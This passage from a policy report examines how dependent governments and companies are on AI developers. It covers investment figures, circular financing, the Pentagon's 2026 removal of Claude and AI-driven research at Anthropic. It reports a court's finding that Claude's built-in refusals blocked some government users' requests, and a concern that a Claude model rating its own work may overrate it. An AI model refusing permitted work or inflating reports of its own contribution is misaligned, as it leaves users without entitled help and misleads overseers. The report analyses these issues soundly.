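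Some evidence suggests that customers change developers. Menlo's estimate of OpenAI's share of company spending fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in 2025. Much of this shift may have come from new customers choosing other developers. When Menlo surveyed companies in 2025, only 11 percent said they had changed developers in the past year, while 66 percent said they had moved to a newer model from their existing developer.

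Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, surveyed 100 technology chiefs in 2025 and found that 37 percent used five or more models, up from 29 percent a year earlier. Many companies use different models for different jobs, so having several does not necessarily give them alternatives. A bank that writes code with one developer's model and answers customers with another's has no backup for either task. Some of the technology chiefs also said that agents had made switching harder, because changing the model can disrupt a long chain of steps.

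The evidence therefore indicates that customers depend moderately on any one developer for simple tasks, where they can send the same request elsewhere. It provides much less information about dependence on agents that work across a company's systems, the use most likely to make officials hesitate to regulate.

### What AI investment adds to growth

Politicians usually quote figures on AI investment rather than AI use. Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, puts AI-related capital spending at more than 90 percent of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Sacks put it at 75 percent for the first quarter of 2026. Such figures make it seem that a rule that slows AI would cause a recession.

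They overstate AI's contribution if they leave out imports. GDP is the value of what a country produces:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports.

When an American company buys a $1 million server made in Taiwan, American investment and imports both rise by $1 million. The two cancel out, so the purchase adds to Taiwan's GDP but leaves American GDP unchanged. Suppose American GDP grows by $100 billion in a year when AI investment grows by $90 billion, and $50 billion of that extra investment is spent on imported equipment. The net contribution of AI investment is then $40 billion, or 40 percent of growth, rather than the 90 percent it appears to be when imports are ignored.

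A share of growth also sounds larger than it is. If the economy grows by 2 percent and AI investment accounts for half of that, AI investment has added 1 percent to GDP. Investment has to keep rising to make the same contribution again. If companies spent as much on data centers next year as this year, AI investment would add nothing to growth, and an official who watched only this figure could mistake steady spending for a sharp fall.

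*Sovereign by necessity?* cites Stanford University's estimate that private investment in American AI companies reached $285.9 billion in 2025, and Anthropic alone raised $65 billion in May 2026. Adding these sums to spending on data centers would count some dollars twice, because AI companies use much of the money they raise to pay for computing.

### Deals between AI companies

The overlap goes further than double counting, because many AI companies invest in their own customers. Dowd's *When the Central Bank of Central Banks Sounds the AI Alarm* notes that the BIS, a bank for central banks, measured this in *Circular relationships among AI firms*, a bulletin published on October 1, 2026. BIS economists studied 1,246 AI companies and found 972 investment relationships between them from 2021 to 2025.

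Hindustan Times' *The interlinked AI business empire and its economics* reports that, by value, AI companies received 55.2 percent of their investment from other AI companies and made 28.7 percent of their own investments in other AI companies.

The economists call an investment circular only if the investor and the company it funds also traded with each other at some point in the period. Such deals made up 16.1 percent of the investments between AI companies but 46.4 percent of their value, so the practice is concentrated in the largest deals. Boursorama's *L'IA se finance à 55% en circuit fermé* reports that in a broad sample of American companies, one side owned shares in the other in only 3.3 percent of customer-supplier relationships. In computing and related infrastructure, 15.2 percent of the relationships included financing.

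In 64 percent of the circular relationships, a company had invested in a customer that bought its products. In February 2026, for example, Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI, with $15 billion up front and the rest if OpenAI met certain conditions. OpenAI agreed to the $100 billion of extra cloud purchases in the same deal. Nvidia has invested in the cloud company CoreWeave, sells it chips and has promised to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others.

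The BIS figures do not measure how much money circulates between suppliers and their customers. If one supplier puts $1 billion into a customer's $10 billion funding round, the economists count the whole $10 billion as circular. There can also be good reasons for such deals. A chip supplier sees how quickly its customer uses chips, so it can judge the customer's prospects better than an outside lender. A customer may invest in a supplier to secure scarce parts.

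The deals create two problems for measuring dependence. The first is that cloud revenue can overstate how much the rest of the economy relies on AI. When a cloud company's investment pays for a developer's computing, the cloud company's sales rise even if no bank or hospital has used the model more. *What Regulators Should Do About The AI Industry's Hidden Financial Loop* (Lee, 2026) notes that much of Microsoft's early $13 billion commitment to OpenAI reportedly took the form of credits for Microsoft's own cloud.

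Circular deals also spread the effects of a sanction to other companies. Nvidia has agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI and to guarantee up to $105 billion for an OpenAI data center in Ohio, according to Liu and Mishra. If a regulator barred OpenAI from training its next model, Nvidia could lose chip sales, its OpenAI shares could fall in value, and it could have to pay on the guarantee. Amazon owns part of both OpenAI and Anthropic. A penalty on one developer can therefore hurt the companies that finance its rivals, so the developers are less separate than they appear from their market shares.

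### Services and share prices

A sanction would often affect investors and users differently. A ban on training new models would mainly hurt investors. A two-week suspension of a widely used model could severely disrupt hospitals but barely move share prices if investors expected the model to return. A suspension that sends customers to a rival may hurt the suspended developer's investors while benefiting the rival's.

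Over a weekend in September 2026, the heads of several AI companies said that the pace of AI development needed to slow. The Standard's *BIS says global market AI momentum showing signs of vulnerability* reports that AI-related shares fell sharply on the Monday, although no customer had lost access to any service. Such a fall would be expected if share prices depend more on future models than on present service. However, a single day's trading is thin evidence, and the BIS published a gloomy report on AI finance the same day, which may also have lowered prices.

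Many households own shares in the largest American technology companies, often through pension funds. Sharma puts the seven largest at about 35 percent of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. If their shares fell by 30 percent and the others stayed level, the index would fall by 10.5 percent. AI alone could account for at most that much, because these companies also sell phones, cars and advertising. But their profits have come to depend more on the value of AI developers. In the first quarter of 2026, the rising value of Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, recorded about $28.7 billion of similar gains.

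Debt makes a fall in AI investment more dangerous than a drop in share prices alone would, because borrowers must repay whether or not their plans succeed. The BIS found that by 2025 technology companies owed over $1 trillion in private credit (loans from investment funds and other lenders outside the banking system), or 44 percent of all private credit. Only part of that is AI debt, but some AI debt doesn't appear on technology companies' accounts. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, a BIS analysis, describes "shadow borrowing", in which separate entities borrow to build data centers and banks provide them with credit lines.

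These arrangements also make the risks hard to see. According to Fortune (2026), the BIS warned in its 2026 annual report that companies disclose little about such deals and that borrowers might pledge the same asset to several lenders. It also warned that disappointing returns could lead to a sudden withdrawal of finance and a long slump in investment. The International Monetary Fund mapped 14 of the largest circular deals in the United States and issued a similar warning in October, according to Flash.gr's *Keiretsu*.

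Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, has connected these financial links to the bank rescues of 2008. CNA's *Fed's Schmid says finances around AI buildout merit watching* reports that he asked at a conference on August 4, 2026, whether AI was "becoming another too big to fail". In September he put the question more precisely to a business group in Kansas City: "are we moving to a too-big-to-fail AI ecosystem?" CNA's *Need to understand if AI "ecosystem" getting too big to fail* reports that he also worries that the Federal Reserve can't easily see what the network of firms and contracts contains.

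Schmid was asking a question, and Reporter.gr notes that he did not claim the industry had reached that point. As his word "ecosystem" indicates, he was concerned with a web of companies whose losses could spread, rather than with one developer that customers couldn't replace. Better substitutes for a developer's models would do little to reduce that risk, since investors could lose money even if every user had moved to a rival.

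His question was also about financial failure, not punishment for an incident. The two could still be connected, as they were when British officials warned US officials that prosecuting HSBC might cause financial instability. A central bank that believed an AI slump could damage lenders might give a similar warning about a ban on training. There is no public evidence that the Federal Reserve has done so.

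### Countries without their own frontier developers

Frontier AI is far more concentrated by country than by company. On Akimitsu's figures, the concentration index for frontier model releases was only about 490 by company in 2025. By country, it rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, although the 2026 figure covers only 23 models released by July. In 2025, American and Chinese organizations released 147 of the 164 frontier models in the sample.

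When Anthropic's models were withdrawn in June 2026, companies and public agencies in allied countries lost access without warning because of a decision their governments had no part in. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, said afterwards that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. A government that depends on a foreign developer has to consider the harm to its own users before it suspends that developer, and it may suffer the same harm if the developer's home government cuts off access.

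Open-weight models offer some protection, because a foreign government can't switch off a copy that already runs on a country's own computers, but how much depends on how capable the model is. In July 2026 British and American government institutes tested the cyberattack skills of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The test used a simulated company network where a full break-in took 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the break-in in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven out of ten.

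This is one of the few direct comparisons between a leading service and a substitute that nobody could withdraw. It suggests that a country cut off from American models would keep a useful but clearly weaker tool for testing its defenses. The result may not apply to office work, where a weaker model could be good enough. The testers also switched off the safeguards that limit what the American models do for ordinary customers, so the gap in everyday use could be smaller.

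The amount countries spend to avoid dependence is another rough measure of how much they fear it. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China each built or revived their own satellite navigation systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. *Sovereign by necessity?* compares this with AI but argues that full independence is unrealistic for most countries, because the cost of training a leading model grows two to three and a half times every year. A navigation satellite, by contrast, remains useful for many years after launch.

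### The measure that would best predict leniency

If officials go easy on a developer because they fear interrupting its service, the best predictor of their leniency should be the loss that would remain after customers had moved what they could elsewhere. To estimate this loss, a researcher would need to know, for each important use, how much of the service customers could restore within a day, a week, a month and six months if they all had to leave at once. The estimate should give extra weight to hospitals, payments and other services whose failure voters would blame on the government.

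No public dataset appears to measure how much the economy depends on any AI developer. Developers know how much each customer uses their models but not what the customer would lose without them. Banks may know their own exit plans but not how many others plan to move to the same rival. Regulators could combine developers' usage data with customers' exit plans, and European financial registers give them a starting point in one industry.

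A ban on training or on new data centers would require a different measure, because the relevant losses would fall on lenders, shareholders and builders. To estimate those losses, a researcher would need to know who owes what to whom, including guarantees and debts held outside company accounts. The BIS bulletin covers some of the ownership and trading links but doesn't estimate the losses from a particular sanction.

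Even accurate measurements might predict leniency badly if officials never saw them and relied instead on the developer's warnings or on a fall in share prices. Researchers would therefore also need officials' estimates from the time of each decision. If those estimates were far above the losses found in exit exercises, the developer would be protected by officials' overestimates as much as by the economy's actual dependence on it.

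## The Pentagon's removal of Claude as a test of military dependence

A contract dispute in 2026 produced rare evidence of how long it takes to replace an AI developer. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow two uses. The Pentagon then ordered its staff and contractors to remove Claude, even though American forces were using it in a war with Iran. About seven months later, the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

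### Claude's head start on classified networks

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon also had Claude Gov, a version for national security users, from March 2025. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting the company a top secret clearance.

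In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic, one of four awards it made to AI developers, each worth up to $200 million. But Manson and Eastland reported in March 2026, in *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it’s deemed firm a supply-chain risk*, that until recently only Anthropic's AI system could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be there, though there may have been secret ones. Staff also liked Claude because it was easy to use.

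Claude Gov came with looser terms than the commercial version. The military could use it to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. Anthropic still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human involvement. The California court found that these two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, and it couldn't alter or switch off a copy the military had installed.

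### The order to remove it

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

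Relations worsened over a military operation abroad, which press reports in the court record identify as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic raised concerns about Claude's part in the operation, and defense officials then doubted whether Claude would work as expected in future ones. In the California court's milder account, an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

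On February 24, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs, to obtain Claude without restrictions.

These threats imply opposite views of how much the Pentagon needed Claude. Forcing a company to supply a product makes sense if nobody else can provide it, but banning the company makes sense only if it can be replaced. At the same meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from. He chose the ban, so he presumably thought the department could manage without Claude. He may also have expected Anthropic to give in before the military lost anything. Hegseth signed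 the formal designation on March 3. The next day, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

Amodei had publicly refused the demand on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months. Trump threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help during that time. He would have had no reason to force the company to stay if the armed forces had not needed its technology in February, though his post said the government did not need it.

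Published dates for the designation differ because it happened in steps. Hegseth announced it on February 27 and signed the formal determination on March 3. Anthropic received the letter on March 4, and a defense official confirmed to Bloomberg on March 5 that the company had been notified.

Reports of the deadline differ too. The Pentagon's Chief Information Officer issued a memo ordering the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. The California court dates the memo to March 5, while the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, dates it to March 6, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The 180 days ended on September 1 or 2, depending on which date is correct. MeriTalk attributed a deadline of September 29 to the president's directive, but that date matches neither the memo's deadline nor the end of Trump's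 six months in late August.

The Pentagon also allowed exemptions from the removal order. Units would presumably request them only for uses of Claude that they couldn't replace in time, so the requests would show where the military depended on it most. There seems to be no public count of the requests.

### Why the exit took months

Civilian agencies dropped Claude much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models within about a week. The Department of Health and Human Services told staff on March 2 to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests it had no complete list of its dependencies when the order came. An agency whose employees mostly use a chatbot to draft and summarize documents can block it in an afternoon and tolerate the inconvenience.

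The military had built Claude into other software. Claude was one of several language models installed in Palantir's Maven Smart System, which armed forces use to analyze intelligence and choose targets. Many of Maven's prompts and workflows had been made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to a Reuters report in Military Times. One source told Reuters that Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of its software. Palantir therefore could not easily move this work to another model, even though Maven already had others installed.

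Contractors could not remove some of the work they had done with Claude by switching models. Trade associations told the California court that their members had no clear guidance on products that contained work done with Anthropic's help. If an engineer used Claude to write part of a logistics program in 2025, that code still runs after the engineer changes tools. Replacing the code would take far longer than replacing the model. The Pentagon later said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, but that probably doesn't mean it replaced all such code.

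Security approval caused more delay. One contractor told Reuters that recertifying systems that ran on Claude could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that recertification takes 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. The Pentagon would have had to do some of this work even if it had kept Anthropic, because it and its cloud providers tested every new Claude model before approving it.

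Staff had their own reasons to be slow. Developers didn't want to lose the agents they had built to search large amounts of data. Some employees delayed replacing Claude because they were still using it to create new workflows, which would have made the eventual move larger. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to wait, hoping that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. Part of the measured exit time therefore came from waiting for the dispute to end, and is weak evidence of how hard Claude was to replace.

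The war with Iran made it easier to justify delaying Claude's removal. People familiar with the matter told Manson and Eastland that Claude had become central to American operations in the war, and a commander in the middle of a campaign has good reason to keep a tool that works. But the war also helped the Pentagon in court, where the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the exclusion while Anthropic challenged it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

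By then the orders had also become confusing, which gave employees who wanted to wait some support for doing so. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in California had temporarily blocked Trump's directive, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under one of the two laws the Pentagon had used. The administration responded by clearing government employees and contractors to continue using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. But Lin had not required the Pentagon to keep Claude, and the exclusion under the other law remained in force.

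### Lost productivity and "minimal disruption"

Staff and contractors told Reuters early in the transition that Claude was better than the alternatives and that removing it was wasteful. One official said some employees had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in tools such as Microsoft Excel. A contractor complained that xAI's Grok, which the government kept using despite its well-known failures, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Another senior official accepted that developers were frustrated but thought they shouldn't have relied on a single tool.

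Michael said in June that the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of the transition. He also said it was deploying OpenAI's models, Google's Gemini and other platforms across classified networks with minimal disruption, MeriTalk reported.

Both accounts could be accurate, because they cover different periods. Users spoke when they were losing Claude and had few replacements, while Michael spoke after several months of adjustment. They may also have meant different things by disruption. A senior official may count only failed missions, and not the time an analyst loses when a search that used to take an hour takes a day.

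Both accounts come from people with a stake in the dispute. The users were mostly anonymous, and some contractors had invested in systems built on Claude. Michael had negotiated with Anthropic, written the four-page assessment that called the company a risk, and then reported on how smoothly Claude's removal was going. Neither side published figures on hours lost, delayed projects or errors made with the replacement models. The users' accounts are evidence that some people lost productivity, but they are weaker evidence of how much the department lost overall.

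The two-thirds figure is also hard to interpret because Michael did not publicly define what he was counting. If he was counting software licenses, the remaining third could have contained most of the difficult work. The timing fits that possibility, since the first two-thirds took three or four months and the last third took about as long, if use ended around the October announcement. Staff waiting for the courts could also explain a slower finish.

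In October a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" and mentioned no exemptions. MeriTalk described this as eight months after the designation, though it was closer to seven. It is unclear when the department stopped using the products, so the Pentagon may have met its early September deadline or missed it by a month.

| Customer | Time | What the time covers |
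|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management | Same day | Blocking access |
| Treasury | About a week | Removing Anthropic's models from its systems |
| Pentagon, as ordered | 180 days | Deadline for removing Anthropic's products |
| Pentagon, as announced | About seven months | Designation to the statement that use had ceased |
| Military contractor, as Saunders estimated | 12 to 18 months | Certifying a new system that replaces an existing one |

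Seven months is only a rough estimate of how long the Pentagon needed to stop using Claude and restore the work it had done. The true figure could be higher if some offices stopped using Claude before their replacements worked properly, or lower if staff wasted the first few weeks or months hoping for a settlement. A more urgent order might have produced a faster exit with greater losses. The Pentagon finished sooner than Saunders's estimate suggested, perhaps because many teams put a new model into an existing system without having to certify a new one.

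The government also continued to seek Anthropic's help with some work that its rivals may not have been able to do as well. In April 2026 Anthropic offered selected users a new model, Mythos, to find and repair weaknesses in software. Press reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. The Pentagon was removing Claude from other offices at the time. This suggests that officials found Anthropic easier to replace in everyday work than in advanced cybersecurity. If the October statement covered the whole department, the agency had also given up Mythos by then, but it is unknown whether it had found an equally capable substitute.

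### Who may restrict lawful military use

The Pentagon mainly argued that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how to fight, within the law. A defense official told Bloomberg that the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Michael said, for example, that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the prohibitions. An officer facing an incoming attack would have little time to wait for the company's answer. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that even uncertainty about what a supplier will permit can harm operations when the military depends on its product.

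Anthropic replied that it knew better than its customer where Claude was likely to fail. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes it possible to monitor Americans in ways lawmakers had not considered when they wrote the existing rules, so requiring surveillance to be "lawful" offered too little protection. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

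In February, Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports. These were the two uses Anthropic prohibited, so if that was true, the prohibitions barely restricted the military at the time. The Pentagon could still object that its plans might change, or that the next supplier might demand broader limits if Anthropic got its way.

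A supplier's refusal amounts to a veto mainly when the buyer has no substitute. When Claude was the only language model in the classified cloud, Anthropic's ban on a use of Claude came close to a ban on using AI for that purpose. Once OpenAI and Google could take over, Anthropic's restrictions limited only what the military could buy from Anthropic. The Pentagon's success in replacing Claude therefore weakens its claim that Anthropic held a veto. The claim would be much stronger if every developer imposed the same restrictions, because the military would have nobody else to buy from.

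The courts divided over the sanction. In August Lin ruled that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticizing them and had denied it a chance to respond first. She also found that they had misapplied a law about adversaries who might sabotage military systems. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but found that Hegseth had no authority to bar every defense contractor from doing any business with Anthropic. A week or so later Michael wrote on X that Anthropic remained a supply chain risk, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

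On September 25, 2026, two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a 2018 act on supply chain security (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The act covers products that someone could manipulate so that they fail or behave differently. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task, even with "noble intentions", RedState reports. The majority also noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

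The courts also differed on how much it mattered that Anthropic could not change an installed model. For Lin, this undermined the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic might interfere during an operation. At the May hearing, Katsas said that AI in three months would be "totally different", so the model the Pentagon would soon need mattered as much as the one it already had, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). His point also applies to dependence, because a military that keeps its installed copy can continue working when its supplier stops cooperating, but it falls behind as rivals and opponents get newer models.

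Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to reconsider the ruling. It argues that the judges turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could cover every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. A victory for Anthropic would remove the designation but not oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude again.

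If the September ruling stands, officials will be able to sanction a developer whose models they consider unreliable without proving bad intent. American regulators had no similar power over Microsoft after the 2023 email breach. But the 2018 act covers what the government and its contractors buy, so officials could not use it to suspend a developer's service to banks or hospitals.

The sanction could still cost a developer far more than the government's contracts are worth. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of restrictions would cut its defense-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers asked what the measures meant for them. These are a litigant's estimates, and Lin's injunction prevented most of the losses. Anthropic kept its two prohibitions despite the risk, so the Pentagon couldn't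 get the terms it wanted even with a credible threat to leave.

### What one replaced supplier implies for the rest

The case is evidence against strong dependence on a single developer. Claude was the military's preferred model, had a head start on classified networks, and was being used in a war. Its users resisted the change, and every replacement needed security approval. The Pentagon still stopped using Claude within about seven months. Most civilian customers could probably switch faster, since few need approval to handle military secrets.

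Some conditions of the Pentagon's switch were unusually favorable, however. The Pentagon chose when to leave, gave itself six months and could turn to several large developers that wanted the work. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break, and Anthropic was willing to help with the move. A regulator that suspended a developer after an incident might give customers much less time, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 when its order made Anthropic withdraw its newest models.

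Timing also helped, because other developers were ready for classified work. Otherwise, the Pentagon might have had to wait for one to pass the same vetting as Anthropic. Anthropic's clearance took 18 months, so a rival that started in March 2026 and took as long would have finished in September 2027. Having four developers under contract therefore did not guarantee that the Pentagon could replace one of them quickly.

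The reason for the break also limits how far it can be compared with an AI incident. The Pentagon removed a developer because it wanted fewer restrictions on AI, and moved the work to developers that would accept its terms. After an incident, officials would be trying to reduce a danger, and switching to a rival would not help if its model had the same flaw. They might also be less willing to act. Hegseth and Trump were openly angry with Anthropic, and Thubron notes in *Anthropic says it will sue Pentagon over supply chain risk label* that Amodei had neither made large donations to Trump nor publicly praised him. The same officials might have worried more about disruption if the developer had been an ally.

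The seven-month figure would not apply to a suspension of every developer, because OpenAI and Google took over Claude's work and their models would be suspended too. The Pentagon could keep running models already installed on its own computers if the order allowed it. Otherwise the whole department would have to return to older software and manual work, like the employees who went back to Excel, but without a new supplier coming.

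## Developers' records of their reliance on AI for AI research

The Pentagon could replace Claude because rival developers had comparable models ready, but Anthropic has no substitute for the unreleased versions of Claude that it uses to build the next ones. A government worried about foreign rivals might be reluctant to take those versions away, because doing so would slow Anthropic's research.

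How much the research would slow depends on how heavily it relies on AI. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research center CSET, says the evidence on this depends almost fully on "patchy, voluntary releases" by AI companies.

### What the developers count

Anthropic publishes the most detail. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines in production software that the company can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90 percent or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code. The 80 percent figure may be too low, because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and software tools generated some of the code not attributed to Claude.

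In September 2026 Anthropic added an index that covers research work as well as code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the company built it. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into categories, with 378 at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how much of the work AI had taken over. The ratings run from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, where Claude "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

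Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude did at least large portions of the task in over 90 percent of the work, but none of the measured work reached AL5.

OpenAI describes its own progress in terms of an "automated research intern", which is a kind of job rather than a share of the work. Google gives a share for its code. Even Anthropic's figures are hard to compare with one another:

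| Measure | Figure | What it counts | Who judges |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Merged code, May 2026 | over 80% | Production lines traced to Claude | Anthropic's software |
| Code per engineer, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level | Lines merged per day | Anthropic's software |
| Staff poll, March 2026 | 4 times (median) | Output compared with having no AI | 130 employees |
| Automation index, August 2026 | 26% | Work that Claude leads | A Claude model |
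| Progress since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Growth in benchmark scores | METR |

Nobody can rank developers by the figures they publish on their use of AI, because each may count the same work differently. Suppose Claude writes 8,000 of a project's 10,000 lines of code, while a researcher chooses the experiment, directs every step and writes the rest. Claude has written 80 percent of the code but led none of the tasks. A rival whose staff worked in the same way could report 90 percent if it counted experimental scripts. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose more uniform measures, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital.

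The index may also exaggerate how suddenly things changed. A task counts as AI-led once a person only has to supervise it, so a modest improvement that moves many tasks past that threshold looks like a large one. Claude did the rating, so any tendency to overrate its own work would raise the score.

### From more code to faster research

Writing code faster speeds up research only as far as the other steps allow. Anthropic invokes Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that says the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the whole. If coding used to take a share *p* of researchers' time and has become *s* times faster, the overall speed-up is

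1 / ((1 − p) + p / s).

If coding took up half of research time and became eight times faster, research would go about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding then took no time, research would only double in speed. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses similar reasoning to interpret the eightfold rise in code, though some of his colleagues reject his assumptions. If every project needed a fixed mix of coding and other work, and the two had taken equal time, code output could not have more than doubled. Since it rose eightfold, some of the extra code must come from work that people used to skip. Anthropic gives an example from April 2026, when Claude made over 800 fixes that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

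Anthropic accepts that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Human review has also limited the gain, as Amdahl's law predicts, because people couldn't review code as fast as Claude produced it. A Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change. The company estimates that such a reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot website. This makes the company more reliant on Claude, since a regulator who took Claude away would remove both the main author of the code and one of its reviewers.

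### What Anthropic would lose without AI

METR's assessment comes closest to estimating that loss. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with access to internal data and interviews, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

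On the benchmark index, research runs at 1.9 times its old pace, a gain of 0.9. If AI accounts for 80 percent of that gain, or 0.72, then without AI research would slow to about 1.2 times its old pace, a loss of 38 percent. At the ends of METR's range, the loss would be 18 or 53 percent. This rough calculation assumes that the causes of the gain simply add up. It may understate the slowdown from losing all AI, because researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period. But it overstates the slowdown from losing only the newest model, since the company could go back to an older one.

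Employees give much higher estimates. The median answer in the March poll was a fourfold gain, which would mean that output falls by three quarters without AI. Infobae reports that by October, staff in informal polls put the gain as high as twelvefold. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and an individual's speedup can differ from the company's. In a May review of Anthropic's earlier risk report, METR (2026) had already objected to a similar survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions.

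Other evidence points to a smaller effect. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests and risks, found no sustained doubling of research speed. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the card's estimate at 1.5 times or more. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released, so the rise from 1.5 to 1.9 in about six weeks doesn't mean research sped up that much.

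The result also depends on the method. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reasonable alternative analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, which may make the models look more capable than they are, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

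In one Anthropic experiment, AI agents worked on getting a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours of work. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

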